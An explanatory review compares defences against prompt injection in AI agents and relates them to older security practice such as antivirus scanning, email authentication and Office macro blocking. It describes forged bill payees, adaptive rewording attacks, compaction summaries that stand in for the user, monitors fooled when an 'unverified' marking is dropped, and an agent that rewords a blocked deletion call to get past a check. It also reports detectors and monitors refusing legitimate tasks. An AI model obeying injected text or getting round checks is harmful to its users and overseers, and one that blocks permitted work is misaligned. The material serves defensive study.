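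AuthGraph, the design by Wang and colleagues, compares what the agent should do with what it did. At the start, a planning model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, then writes an authorization graph that lists the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each important argument. Another model reads the agent's whole run and builds a second graph of what happened. An injection may mislead this model, so the final check on arguments uses the original tool outputs instead of the model's account.

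For the bill, the authorization graph would list two steps, reading the file and then making a payment, and require the payee to come from the file-reading tool. If the stranger had hidden the false account number in a transaction record, AuthGraph would search the file for the number, fail to find it and block the payment. But when the stranger has written the number in the bill file itself, AuthGraph finds it there and allows the payment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude such cases from what AuthGraph is meant to stop.

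AuthGraph records which tool supplied a value, not who wrote it. Under the labels assumed above, AgentCap refuses both the electricity company's account number and the stranger's, while AuthGraph accepts both. To pay the company and refuse the stranger, either system would need a record of who wrote the bill, such as a verified signature from the company.

The next table shows results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, in per cent. The attacks are fixed, and the two groups of researchers used different versions of the test.

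| Design | Tested by | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Wang and colleagues | 79 | 40 |
| Progent | Wang and colleagues | 76 | 2 |
| DRIFT | Wang and colleagues | 70 | 2 |
| AuthGraph | Wang and colleagues | 76 | 1 |
| No defence | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 81 | 46 |
| Progent | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 68 | More than 5 |
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 78 | 5 |

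Each group's design did best or nearly best in the group's own test. Progent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 3 percentage points in one test and 13 in the other, so small differences between designs mean little. All the designs stopped most of the fixed attacks.

### An adaptive test

PIGuard also looked perfect against fixed attacks until attackers adapted to it. *AutoDojo* applies the same adaptive attack to detectors and to system-level defences, which restrict what the agent can do. Another model writes a new injection and revises it over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. The table gives the results, in per cent, for a GPT-4o-mini agent in the banking, Slack and travel environments. DataFilter uses a model to remove injected text. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user.

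| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, banking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 67.4 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 56.3 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 40.3 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

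The adaptive attack raised PIGuard's failure rate from zero to more than a quarter, and to more than half in banking, but had almost no effect on Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in banking with any of the five models tested. CaMeL also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by far the most, to less than half the number without a defence. The size of the reduction depends on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 52.6 per cent of ordinary tasks under CaMeL, against 77.2 per cent without it.

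With GPT-5.4-mini, 1.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, all of them in the travel environment. Fixed and adaptive attacks had the same success rate. In the successful attacks, the attacker may only have wanted the agent to tell the user something, such as that a hotel is excellent. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo counts some attacks as successes even though they only change text and trigger no forbidden tool call.

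The benchmark also groups users' requests by how much they leave open. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the request stated the action and all its details, and in 54.2 per cent when it left the whole action to outside text. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was at or below 11 per cent in every category on the three main models. The full tables include one worse result, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent in 5 of the 24 cases that left the whole action open.

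Several people who built *AutoDojo* also worked on ROPE and DRIFT. *AutoDojo*'s attacker had a small budget and did not know which defence the agent used. It searched for persuasive text, whereas someone who had read the policy might look for a harmful action that the policy permits.

### Why rewording does not change the decision

A detector's score depends on the text, so an attacker can keep changing the text until the score falls. In CaMeL or FIDES, the final decision depends instead on the tool, the sources of the arguments and the policy. If a stranger tries a hundred versions of the planted request in the bill file, and each one persuades the model to name the stranger's account, the payee still comes from the file every time, so the policy refuses the payment.

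This also deprives an automated attacker of feedback. The search in *AutoDojo* compares how often different injections succeed, so when every version fails, it can't rank one wording above another.

The text-only bound doesn't apply either, because a reliable label shows who wrote the text. An instruction from an untrusted source gains no authority by matching a legitimate one word for word.

Rewording an attack can still help wherever a model makes part of the decision. DRIFT uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, which is in effect a detector inside the system. The adaptive attack more than doubled DRIFT's failure rate on each of the benchmark's three main models, although the highest rate was only 9.0 per cent.

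AuthGraph also relies partly on a model's judgement. Its code blocks some calls outright and searches for exact matches to argument values. If that search fails, a model judges the arguments. A model also decides whether an unexpected tool call is a harmless extra step. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on unexpected tools, attack success rose from 1 to 21 per cent. An adaptive attacker would probably concentrate on that check, but their published tests use fixed attacks.

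An injection can also influence anything the policy doesn't restrict. If the policy permits payees from the file, the stranger can try different wordings until the quarantined model extracts the wrong account. If it permits untrusted text in a message, the stranger can affect the message's content. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person.

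### Errors in the policy, the labels and the trusted code

Source checks shift the attacker's opportunities from the wording of the injected text to gaps in the system's configuration. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap on GPT-4o only aimed to change the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls does not cover. Others put the attacker's value in an argument that the policy did not protect, or used a data field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

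A policy can also block one route to an action and leave another open. A bank might protect the payee of an immediate transfer but not of a scheduled one, so the stranger's request would only need to name a later date. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in the coding agent OpenCode, whose Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves the command shell available. Of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, the agent could bring about the same 537 in Plan mode as in normal mode.

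A model that writes the policy may misread the user. AuthGraph's planning model writes its first graph without reading outside text, so an injection cannot influence that graph. The graph can still name the wrong tool or permit too broad a source. When later steps depend on what the agent finds, the planning model reads the tool output and extends the graph. An injection can influence this extension, although code limits the extension to tools that the first graph listed for that step. Developers can test a written policy before anyone uses it. AgentCap's analysis program found a permission to delete customers that no agent could obtain because two rules conflicted. The program can also find dangerous combinations of permissions, but it can't detect that a developer has trusted the wrong source.

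Labels fail when a trusted source carries an attacker's text. Someone who breaks into the accountant's mailbox can send requests that are correctly labelled as coming from it. Labels can also disappear when an agent summarises what it has read, and cautious labels block legitimate work.

Finally, the checking code has to run on every call. Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, an old security principle that means checking each access when it happens instead of relying on a permission granted earlier. FIDES assigns labels through small wrapper programs around the tools, so an error in one wrapper could mislabel everything that tool returns. AgentCap depends on the agent reaching tools only through AgentCap's gateway. Chen and colleagues found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode. The consequences depended on whether another barrier, such as a sandbox that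 limits what a command can access, still applied.

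## When does tracking sources fail or block legitimate work?

Tracking sources fails when the system loses the record of who wrote something, or when a correctly recorded source is dishonest or mistaken. It blocks legitimate work when the user wants the agent to act on a stranger's text, or when the policy treats so much of what the agent has read as untrusted that it blocks most actions. Each problem has a remedy, but some remedies need a person or a model to judge content again.

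### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

A user who says "do what this email asks" has the authority to give that order, but the details come from whoever wrote the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict defences mishandle such cases. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. If a defence cuts off all influence from outside content, the agent ignores this statement even if the department head did approve the refund.

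The objection is sound against a system that never lets outside text affect its actions, but a system that records sources can check the email's claim. The email shows only that its sender claims the head's approval. The system can look for that approval in a message from the head's own account or in a database the sender can't edit, and pay the refund if it is there. If the head approved it only in conversation, no record exists and the agent has to ask someone.

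AgentDojo understates how much restricting outside text interferes with legitimate work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark do, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL and DRIFT, which plan from the user's request, lost much of their ability to complete tasks. (Li and two of the same colleagues had helped to build DRIFT.) Progent also did much worse, because accurate permissions are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Two text-only detectors, Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard, did no better. They mistook the helpful instructions for malicious ones, and agents using them completed almost no tasks.

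Fei and colleagues measured a similar problem with a landlord's notice. The user gives the agent her landlord's account number, asks what a new notice says, and then tells the agent to do as the notice asks. The notice gives a different account number. When the agent's permissions were written from her messages alone, they allowed a payment to the new account in none of 80 sessions with gpt-4o writing them and in 8 of 80 with gpt-5.5. The notice came from an attacker, so the refusals were correct, but the same permissions would also have blocked payments requested by a genuine notice. Progent can add permissions after the agent has read a document, but it then relies on the document.

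*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an agent that extends FIDES, the system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Before PRUDENTIA reads an untrusted email, it can ask the user to endorse the email. Endorsement changes the email's label to trusted. If the email contains a to-do list of ten items that each need a consequential action, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

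A user who endorses an email vouches for all of it, including anything a stranger has added. She has to judge its content, and a plausible forgery can fool her, but unlike a detector, she has the authority to decide. A narrower endorsement would reduce the risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, so a user could let an emailed list determine which groceries to buy but not whom to pay.

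The agent can't safely give the endorsement itself once it has read the email, because the email may have persuaded it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agent programs in which a value stays untrusted if untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse it.

### When a summary takes the user's place

When a long conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, the harness asks a model to summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other products does the same.

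Progent takes the user's request from the latest user message, so after compaction it may treat a model's summary as though the user had written it. In the earlier March spending example, Progent had blocked a transfer, but the summary listed it as unfinished work. Progent then used the summary to derive a new policy that permitted exactly one transfer, to the attacker. It enforced its policy correctly both before and after compaction. In 100 test cases, the attacker's action succeeded after compaction 31 times with Progent and 33 times with no defence.

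In the landlord test, this happened even though the user had stated the payee herself. She gave the landlord's account number and asked about the notice, the session was compacted, and she then asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payments to the notice's account in 91 per cent of 320 cases when gpt-4o wrote them and in 59 per cent when gpt-5.5 did. Policies derived from the user's own words never did. The summaries had recorded both account numbers, mostly without marking the notice's number as suspicious. When gpt-5.4-mini read the summary and acted under a policy derived from it, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

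Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to derive a policy for each request. Progent's own integrations derive one policy per session, which a later summary can't alter. But with a single policy, the agent completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when each request got a new policy. The researchers also generated policies offline from Claude Code's summaries, so they did not demonstrate a theft in the product. When they planted an instruction, Claude Code's summary recorded it as declined, and the policy excluded the attacker's account. When the notice contained only a field labelled as the rent account, the policy allowed the attacker's account in 4 of 5 sessions.

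Their repair gives the agent and the policy generator different texts to read:

1. When a user's message arrives, the harness numbers it and attaches a code computed with a secret key that the agent can't read.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the user's messages unchanged and computes another code over the complete list, in order. A model can summarise everything else.
3. Before anyone derives a new policy, a gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. It passes only the user's messages to the policy generator, while the agent still reads the summary.
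4. If a check fails, the policy permits no tool calls.

Codes on individual messages would not be enough. An attacker could resend an old request with its valid code, or leave out a message in which the user cancelled a payment. The check on order stops the first attack, and the check on the number of messages stops the second.

Fei and colleagues replayed 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions with different combinations of policy and agent input.

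| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool output | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool output | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
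| User's request, no compaction | Full transcript | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got through the gate had also succeeded without compaction, so compaction did not cause it. Moving the summary into a tool output did almost as well as the gate in these sessions. But in the landlord test, a policy derived from the latest message alone left the payee unrestricted every time, because the user had given the account number in an earlier message.

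The researchers also tried eight ways of forging, replaying, reordering or omitting messages. In 608 trials, the gate never passed on attacker-supplied text or an incomplete list, even though it doesn't judge whether text looks suspicious. Checking took less than half a millisecond per request. The designers ran these tests themselves on replayed sessions, and the guarantee fails if the agent can reach the keys.

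OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the reviewer that compares Codex's actions with what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary to claim that the user wanted a payment sent to the attacker. The earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new version approved none. When the summary was unaltered and the user had told the agent to follow the landlord's notice, both versions approved 2 of 33 payments.

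Compaction can also lose constraints the user set. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark in which summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of the user's constraints. Carrying the user's messages forward unchanged would preserve the constraints for the policy generator, even if the agent no longer reads those messages.

### When a note loses the word "unverified"

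Agents also pass notes to one another, and a shortened note can keep a claim but drop the warning attached to it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested how this affects a monitor, a model that approves or refuses proposed actions. One of the 40 risky actions gave a contractor temporary access to a company's analytics. One version of the accompanying note contained a planning agent's assertion that the action was authorised, marked as unverified. The other contained only the claim that the action was authorised.

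Without the marking, approval of risky actions rose from 5 to 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9 to 98 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and from 48 to nearly 100 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the eleven monitors ignored the marking, and Mistral-7B approved everything in both versions. The shorter note also left out who made the claim, so the comparison changes two things. But naming a source was a weak substitute for the marking. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87 per cent of risky actions when the note attributed the claim to the requester, compared with 16 per cent when it called the claim unverified.

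Hu then passed marked notes through an ordinary summariser and a program that compresses notes for storage. Three monitors had approved at most 5 per cent of risky actions while the marking was intact, but they approved 57 to 81 per cent after this processing. Even with the marking intact, the monitors were not good at telling risky actions from safe ones, since Qwen2.5-14B also refused every safe request.

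Better-written notes did not reliably solve the problem. A stronger summariser kept some wording about verification in 98 per cent of notes, but two monitors still approved 43 and 48 per cent of risky actions. In some of those notes, the summariser had moved the warning away from the claim. Telling monitors to demand verified authorisation removed the effect for two Qwen models, worsened it for a smaller one and made Llama refuse many legitimate requests.

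Hu recommended storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, but did not build such a system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports evidence that this can work for stored memories. When agents condensed their memories, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

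The writer of a note must not be able to set that field, because a label inside a message is only another claim (*The Envelope Layer*, 2026). If only the harness can set it, policy code can refuse an unverified claim no matter how a summariser phrased it.

### When the recorded source is wrong

Fei and colleagues' gate protects only what the user states herself. If she lets a bill name the payee, the system still has to authenticate the bill's source. They also assign trust to each field of a tool's output separately, because a bank's tool may report the user's balance reliably but also return a payment description that a stranger typed.

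Correct labels don't help against a thief who has broken into the accountant's mailbox. The best defence is to limit what the accountant may ask for. If the user authorised the accountant to request documents for the March accounts, the thief can obtain those documents but can't use the same permission to make a payment. The user can also withdraw the permission once somebody discovers the break-in.

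Checking the content against other records can catch some attacks that source tracking misses. In a test from *ClawSafety* (2026), an email from a team's treasurer, its most trusted sender, asked an agent to update some configuration values. The agent compared the values with five local files, which agreed with one another but not with the email, and flagged the account as likely compromised. A rule based only on the sender would have trusted the email because the sender was genuine.

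The comparison depends on the attacker not having changed the other files. It also can't distinguish a false change from a real one that nobody has recorded yet, because both conflict with every existing file. A conflict is therefore a reason for the agent to ask someone who knows whether the change is real. For a payment, that usually means confirming it through another channel, such as a phone call to a number the firm already has.

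Some attacks don't need an unauthorised action. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes how outside text can steer an agent's judgement without containing an instruction. For instance, if a user asks which of three suppliers is best, a supplier's brochure may mislead the agent into recommending that supplier. The user wanted the agent to read the brochure, and the agent can't tell which of its claims are true just from knowing who wrote it, so a person or model still has to evaluate them.

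### When caution blocks ordinary work

Because labels only become stricter as an agent reads, one document can restrict a whole session. For example, after the agent reads a document that only employees may see, it can't email anything to an outsider for the rest of the session, even if the email has nothing to do with the document.

*APPA* (2026) describes a system that lets developers declare trusted transformations, programs whose output carries a label fixed in advance. A program that extracts only a date from a stranger's web page could then pass the date on without restricting the whole session. But if developers declare a label that is too permissive, an attacker's data can pass a check that should have stopped it.

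Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual tests exaggerate how much source tracking hinders agents. Systems that track sources have cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30 per cent. The tests count a blocked call as a failure for the protected agent, but let the unprotected agent act without asking anyone. Real products often ask for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, requires the user to approve any tool call that does more than read.

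Researchers measured how often an agent would interrupt its user by counting the approvals it would need. Basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because the agent had to ask only about calls that the policy could not clear. PRUDENTIA cut them by a factor of up to 1.9, and when no approvals were available it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES. These figures come from harmless sessions and assume that the user approves every call, so they don't show whether a busy user would notice an attack among the requests.

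*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. That could lift restrictions on an agent that read a web page but didn't use it. But it would bring back an uncertain score that an attacker could try to lower. Ahad and colleagues also found that influence is a poor guide to authority.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that depends on content in another way. AGATE uses ordinary program code to make two separate checks. The first is whether the operator or an approval issued through the harness authorises the call. The second is where the data in the call came from, which AGATE works out by storing short fragments of what the agent reads and looking for them in later calls.

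The authorisation check does not depend on wording. In one task, a memory file falsely claimed that the user had approved refunds indefinitely. When the operator had declared no permitted tools, AGATE refused the refund because nobody had issued a permission. But if the operator permits a tool broadly, the check on data has to catch any misuse, and an agent can get around that check by rewriting the call.

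In a mailbox clean-up task, an agent was supposed to delete mail permanently only with standing permission or current confirmation, but a memory file contained a forged permission. AGATE blocked one call because its text matched data from a restricted source. The agent then changed the parameters, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. FIDES would not have lost track of the source this way, because its labels don't depend on the words a model uses.

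AGATE also stopped harmless work. It made eight refusals across six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios. Five came from legitimate reuse of text, two from coincidental matches between file names, and one from a correct application of the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. In a separate fix, they stopped checking descriptions and justifications in shell commands, which removed four false refusals. Text that a user wants copied into a file or message can still trigger a false refusal.

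AGATE searches for copied text, which is a form of content inspection, and it made the same two kinds of error a detector makes. It missed a reworded call and blocked legitimate copying. Labels that follow every output avoid the first error, but they would also restrict legitimate copying unless the policy or the user trusts the source.

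## How did older fields of computer security divide the work between scanning content and checking sources?

Defenders against computer viruses and malicious email kept both content scanning and source checks, and used them for different purposes. With Office macros, a source check largely replaced scanning, but only for deciding whether Office may run code in a file from the internet.

### Scanning programs

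The oldest antivirus method is signature scanning. An analyst studies a sample of a virus, picks a sequence of bytes that legitimate programs are very unlikely to contain, and adds it to a list. The scanner searches each file for every sequence on the list. This method raises few false alarms, but it can't find a virus until somebody has analysed a copy.

To catch new viruses, a detector has to work out what an unfamiliar program does. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs and proved that no detector can always tell whether a program is one.

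1. Suppose that a detector always judges correctly whether a program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program that runs this detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector judges it harmless.
3. If the detector judges it harmless, the program infects others, so the detector is wrong.
4. If the detector judges it a virus, the program infects nothing, so the detector is wrong again.

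The proof rules out a perfect detector but doesn't limit how good an imperfect one can be. A scanner could flag Cohen's program and raise one false alarm, about a program nobody needs. The text-only bound for injected requests is a different kind of limit because, while a program's code determines whether it infects other files, however hard that is to work out, the words of a forged bill don't determine who wrote it.

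Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other parts of malware analysis. For example, no general method can always decide whether a program will unpack hidden code, or whether it is waiting for a trigger before it acts.

Attackers got past signatures by writing malware that encrypts its own body with a new key in each copy, so copies share few bytes, and later malware that rewrites its own code. Neither method needed anything as contrived as Cohen's program. Antivirus companies responded by running suspect files in a simulated computer until the hidden code appeared, and by watching what programs do. This broader kind of scanning is still widely used. Microsoft reports blocking about 4.5 million new malware attempts a day (*Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, 2025), though that figure doesn't show how many it misses.

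### Approving programs

An allowlist specifies what may run instead of what to block. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) defines an application whitelist as a list of the applications and components that an organisation authorises for use. The operating system refuses to run anything else. A virus can't get past the list by changing its form, because no form of it is on the list. Similarly, rewording an injection doesn't get it past a policy that checks only where the payee came from.

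A list of allowed programs can identify each program by its hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Each hash matches one exact file, so every update needs a new entry. With code signing, the list can instead allow any program that a particular publisher has signed. A certificate from a recognised authority links the publisher's public key to its name. This saves work, but the list allows everything the publisher signs. The certificate shows only who the publisher is, and a dishonest company can buy one.

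Signatures stop being reliable evidence of a source when someone steals the signing key. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, had some components with valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies whose private keys someone had apparently stolen. Windows checked the signatures correctly but accepted the code as coming from those companies, just as a mail system would accept a thief's message sent from an accountant's mailbox. Microsoft (2025), in its *Digital Defense Report*, calls the theft of a signing key the most catastrophic scenario in identity security. It is discussing keys used to authenticate users' logins, but the same reasoning applies to keys used to sign code.

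Attackers can also use programs that are already on the list. In an attack called ClickFix, which surged from November 2024, they use a fake pop-up or support message to persuade a user to copy and run a command. The command runs in PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, or in another Windows program, and loads malware directly into memory. ClickFix accounted for 47 per cent of the initial break-ins in notifications from Microsoft's Defender Experts service over the previous year, compared with 35 per cent for phishing.

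ClickFix is another confused deputy. PowerShell is an approved program and the user has the right to run it, but a stranger supplied the command. An allowlist that names PowerShell lets it run regardless of who supplied the command. Microsoft recommends both limiting what PowerShell may do and returning to detection, such as logging scripts and looking for a command window that opens soon after someone uses the clipboard.

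*NIST Offers Guidance on Using Technology to Prevent Intrusions, Malware* (CHIPS, 2015) describes allowlisting as one of several techniques that complement each other, not as a replacement for other defences. How well it works depends largely on the machine. A cash dispenser runs the same few programs for years, so its owner can list them all. A programmer's laptop frequently runs new code, much of it written by strangers, and a strict list would stop the programmer from working.

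### Email filters and sender authentication

Spam filters score messages by their wording, links and other features, including what is known about the sender. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If Google's own figures are right, fewer than about 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through.

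Email's original design let a sender write any address in the From line. Three later standards let the receiving server check the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending server. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the Return-Path, an address for bounced mail that readers rarely see, and checks that the sending server is on that domain's list.
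2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The sending domain signs the message, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the domain publishes. If someone changes the signed content on the way, the check fails.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the address that the reader sees. It requires that SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches the one in the From line. IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard from the body that maintains internet protocols, also lets the domain's owner state how receivers should handle mail that fails.

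SPF and DKIM are not enough without DMARC, because a thief can pass both checks using his own domain and still put the electricity company's address in the From line. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) calls this the identifier alignment problem. The next table shows how the checks treat four ways of sending a forged bill, assuming the thief has set up SPF and DKIM for any domain he owns.

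| How the thief sends the forged bill | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From his own domain, with the company's address in the From line | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| From a domain he registered with a name like the company's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| From his own domain, with the company's name as the display name | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| From the company's real mailbox, after breaking in | Pass | Pass | Pass |

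The last three pass because DMARC only checks whether the domain in the From line really sent the message, not who owns the domain or what they want. Suped's *RFC 9989 explained the DMARC changes security leaders should know* notes that DMARC does not stop lookalike domains or false display names.

On 1 June 2026, one attacker using a false display name reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Some messages claimed to come from the chief executive and asked payroll to change the account that received a salary. The attacker sent them through Amazon's bulk-mail service from a Slovak domain set up for DKIM, so they passed SPF and their DKIM signature matched the From domain. They contained no malicious link or attachment for a scanner to find.

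Such fraud often begins with a generic message. In the second quarter of 2026, 87 to 92 per cent of the first messages in the email frauds that Microsoft tracked were openings like "Are you at your desk?", and only 3 to 8 per cent asked directly for a transaction or document. An honest colleague might ask the same question, so the wording alone does little to help a filter tell fraudulent messages from honest ones. Filters can use many other clues, though. Microsoft did identify these messages, and in the June campaign it found traces of the software that had generated them.

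*PiMRef* (2025) shows how content scanning and source checking can depend on each other. Its phishing detector compares the identity an email claims with the domain it came from, so it flags an email that claims to be from the electricity company but comes from an unrelated domain. This comparison misses an email that forges the company's exact domain, so the detector relies on SPF, DKIM and DMARC to reject that email first. In PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, only 10 per cent of messages had a forged sender address. Attackers may have stopped forging addresses partly because receivers now check them, so the low share doesn't show that authentication is unimportant.

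### Why mail providers could not simply reject unverified senders

For years, too few domains had published the records needed to check email senders. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) scanned 251 million domains and found SPF records on 31 per cent and DMARC records on 3 per cent. About half of those DMARC records specified no action on failures. SPF was more common on popular sites. Earlier surveys cited in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 37 to 54 per cent of the top million domains.

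Legitimate mail can also fail the checks. A server that forwards a message isn't on the original sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds text to a message breaks its DKIM signature. The IETF published a revised DMARC as a formal standard on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026), but the problem remains. PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489* reports that the new text advises against strict rejection where mailing lists are common.

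A source check can also be too coarse. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) gives the example of a domain whose SPF record authorises every server its web host lists. If the host doesn't control which addresses its customers send from, another customer can send mail that passes SPF for that domain.

Google and Yahoo were large enough to change senders' habits. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and Kumaran reports that unauthenticated messages fell by 75 per cent. In February 2024 it set stricter rules for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo backed the same changes. Under Google's guidelines, these senders must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.30 per cent. According to its *Email sender guidelines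 FAQ*, Google began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, including by rejecting messages.

In *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Valimail, which sells DMARC services, relays Google's statement to Forbes that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. The figures show that senders complied with authentication requirements, but they don't measure fraud. The payroll campaign of June 2026, for example, would have counted as authenticated mail.

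The spam limit is the rule most relevant to injection. Google checks who sent the mail and also considers the recipients' judgement of what they received. Authentication makes that judgement more useful, because a verified domain has a history that spammers can't escape by writing a different address in the From line. Spammers can still register new domains, so filters have to judge senders without a history by what they write and how they send it.

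### Blocking macros from the internet

A macro is a small program stored inside a Word or Excel file. Criminals used macros for years to install malware. Scanners examined the macro code, and attackers disguised it the same way they disguised other malware. Office also showed a warning with a button to enable the macros, and attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to press it. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* reports that when Microsoft announced a new rule for macros in February 2022, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said that users will click through any warning.

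The rule uses the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet, including downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out the order of the checks for a marked file:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or company has declared a trusted location, Office runs the macros.
2. If the macros have a valid signature from a publisher that the device trusts, Office runs them.
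3. Otherwise Office follows any policy the company has set.
4. If there is no policy and the user enabled this file's macros before the change, Office runs them.
5. In every other case Office blocks the macros and shows a banner with no button to enable them.

None of these steps examines what the macro does. Microsoft added the block to a preview version of Office in April 2022 and later rolled it back briefly, as Sophos reported in *That didn't last*. It began releasing the block to the main version on 27 July. Microsoft had also disabled an older type of Excel macro, XL4, by default.

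Proofpoint counted attacks by email campaign in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022). IBM's X-Force researchers measured the volume of spam containing documents with VBA macros, the main type of macro.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Use of macro-enabled attachments (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | Down about 66% |
| Campaigns with container or shortcut files (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | Up nearly 175% |
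| Campaigns with shortcut files alone (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | Up 1,675% |
| Spam with VBA macro documents (IBM) | 2023, against a year earlier | Down 93% |

The enormous rise in shortcut files started from a very low base. Much of the fall in macros came before Microsoft switched on the block for most users, so criminals seem to have reacted to the announcements. Single groups can also move these figures, and Proofpoint attributes a March 2022 spike in XL4 macros to the gang behind the Emotet malware. But the decline lasted. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that by early 2023 macros had "barely made an appearance" in the data.

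Attackers mostly looked for places where the label went missing. A container file, such as an ISO disk image, got the Mark of the Web when it arrived, but in 2022 the spreadsheet inside it did not. Microsoft notes that files synced through OneDrive also have no mark, and that Windows adds it only on NTFS disks. The same fault occurs when an agent summarises a document and the summary loses the document's label.

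The exceptions for trusted sources also have a weakness. Microsoft warns that Office runs every macro signed with a trusted publisher's certificate, and that companies must control who can save files to a trusted location, since trusting a shared folder means trusting everyone who can write to it.

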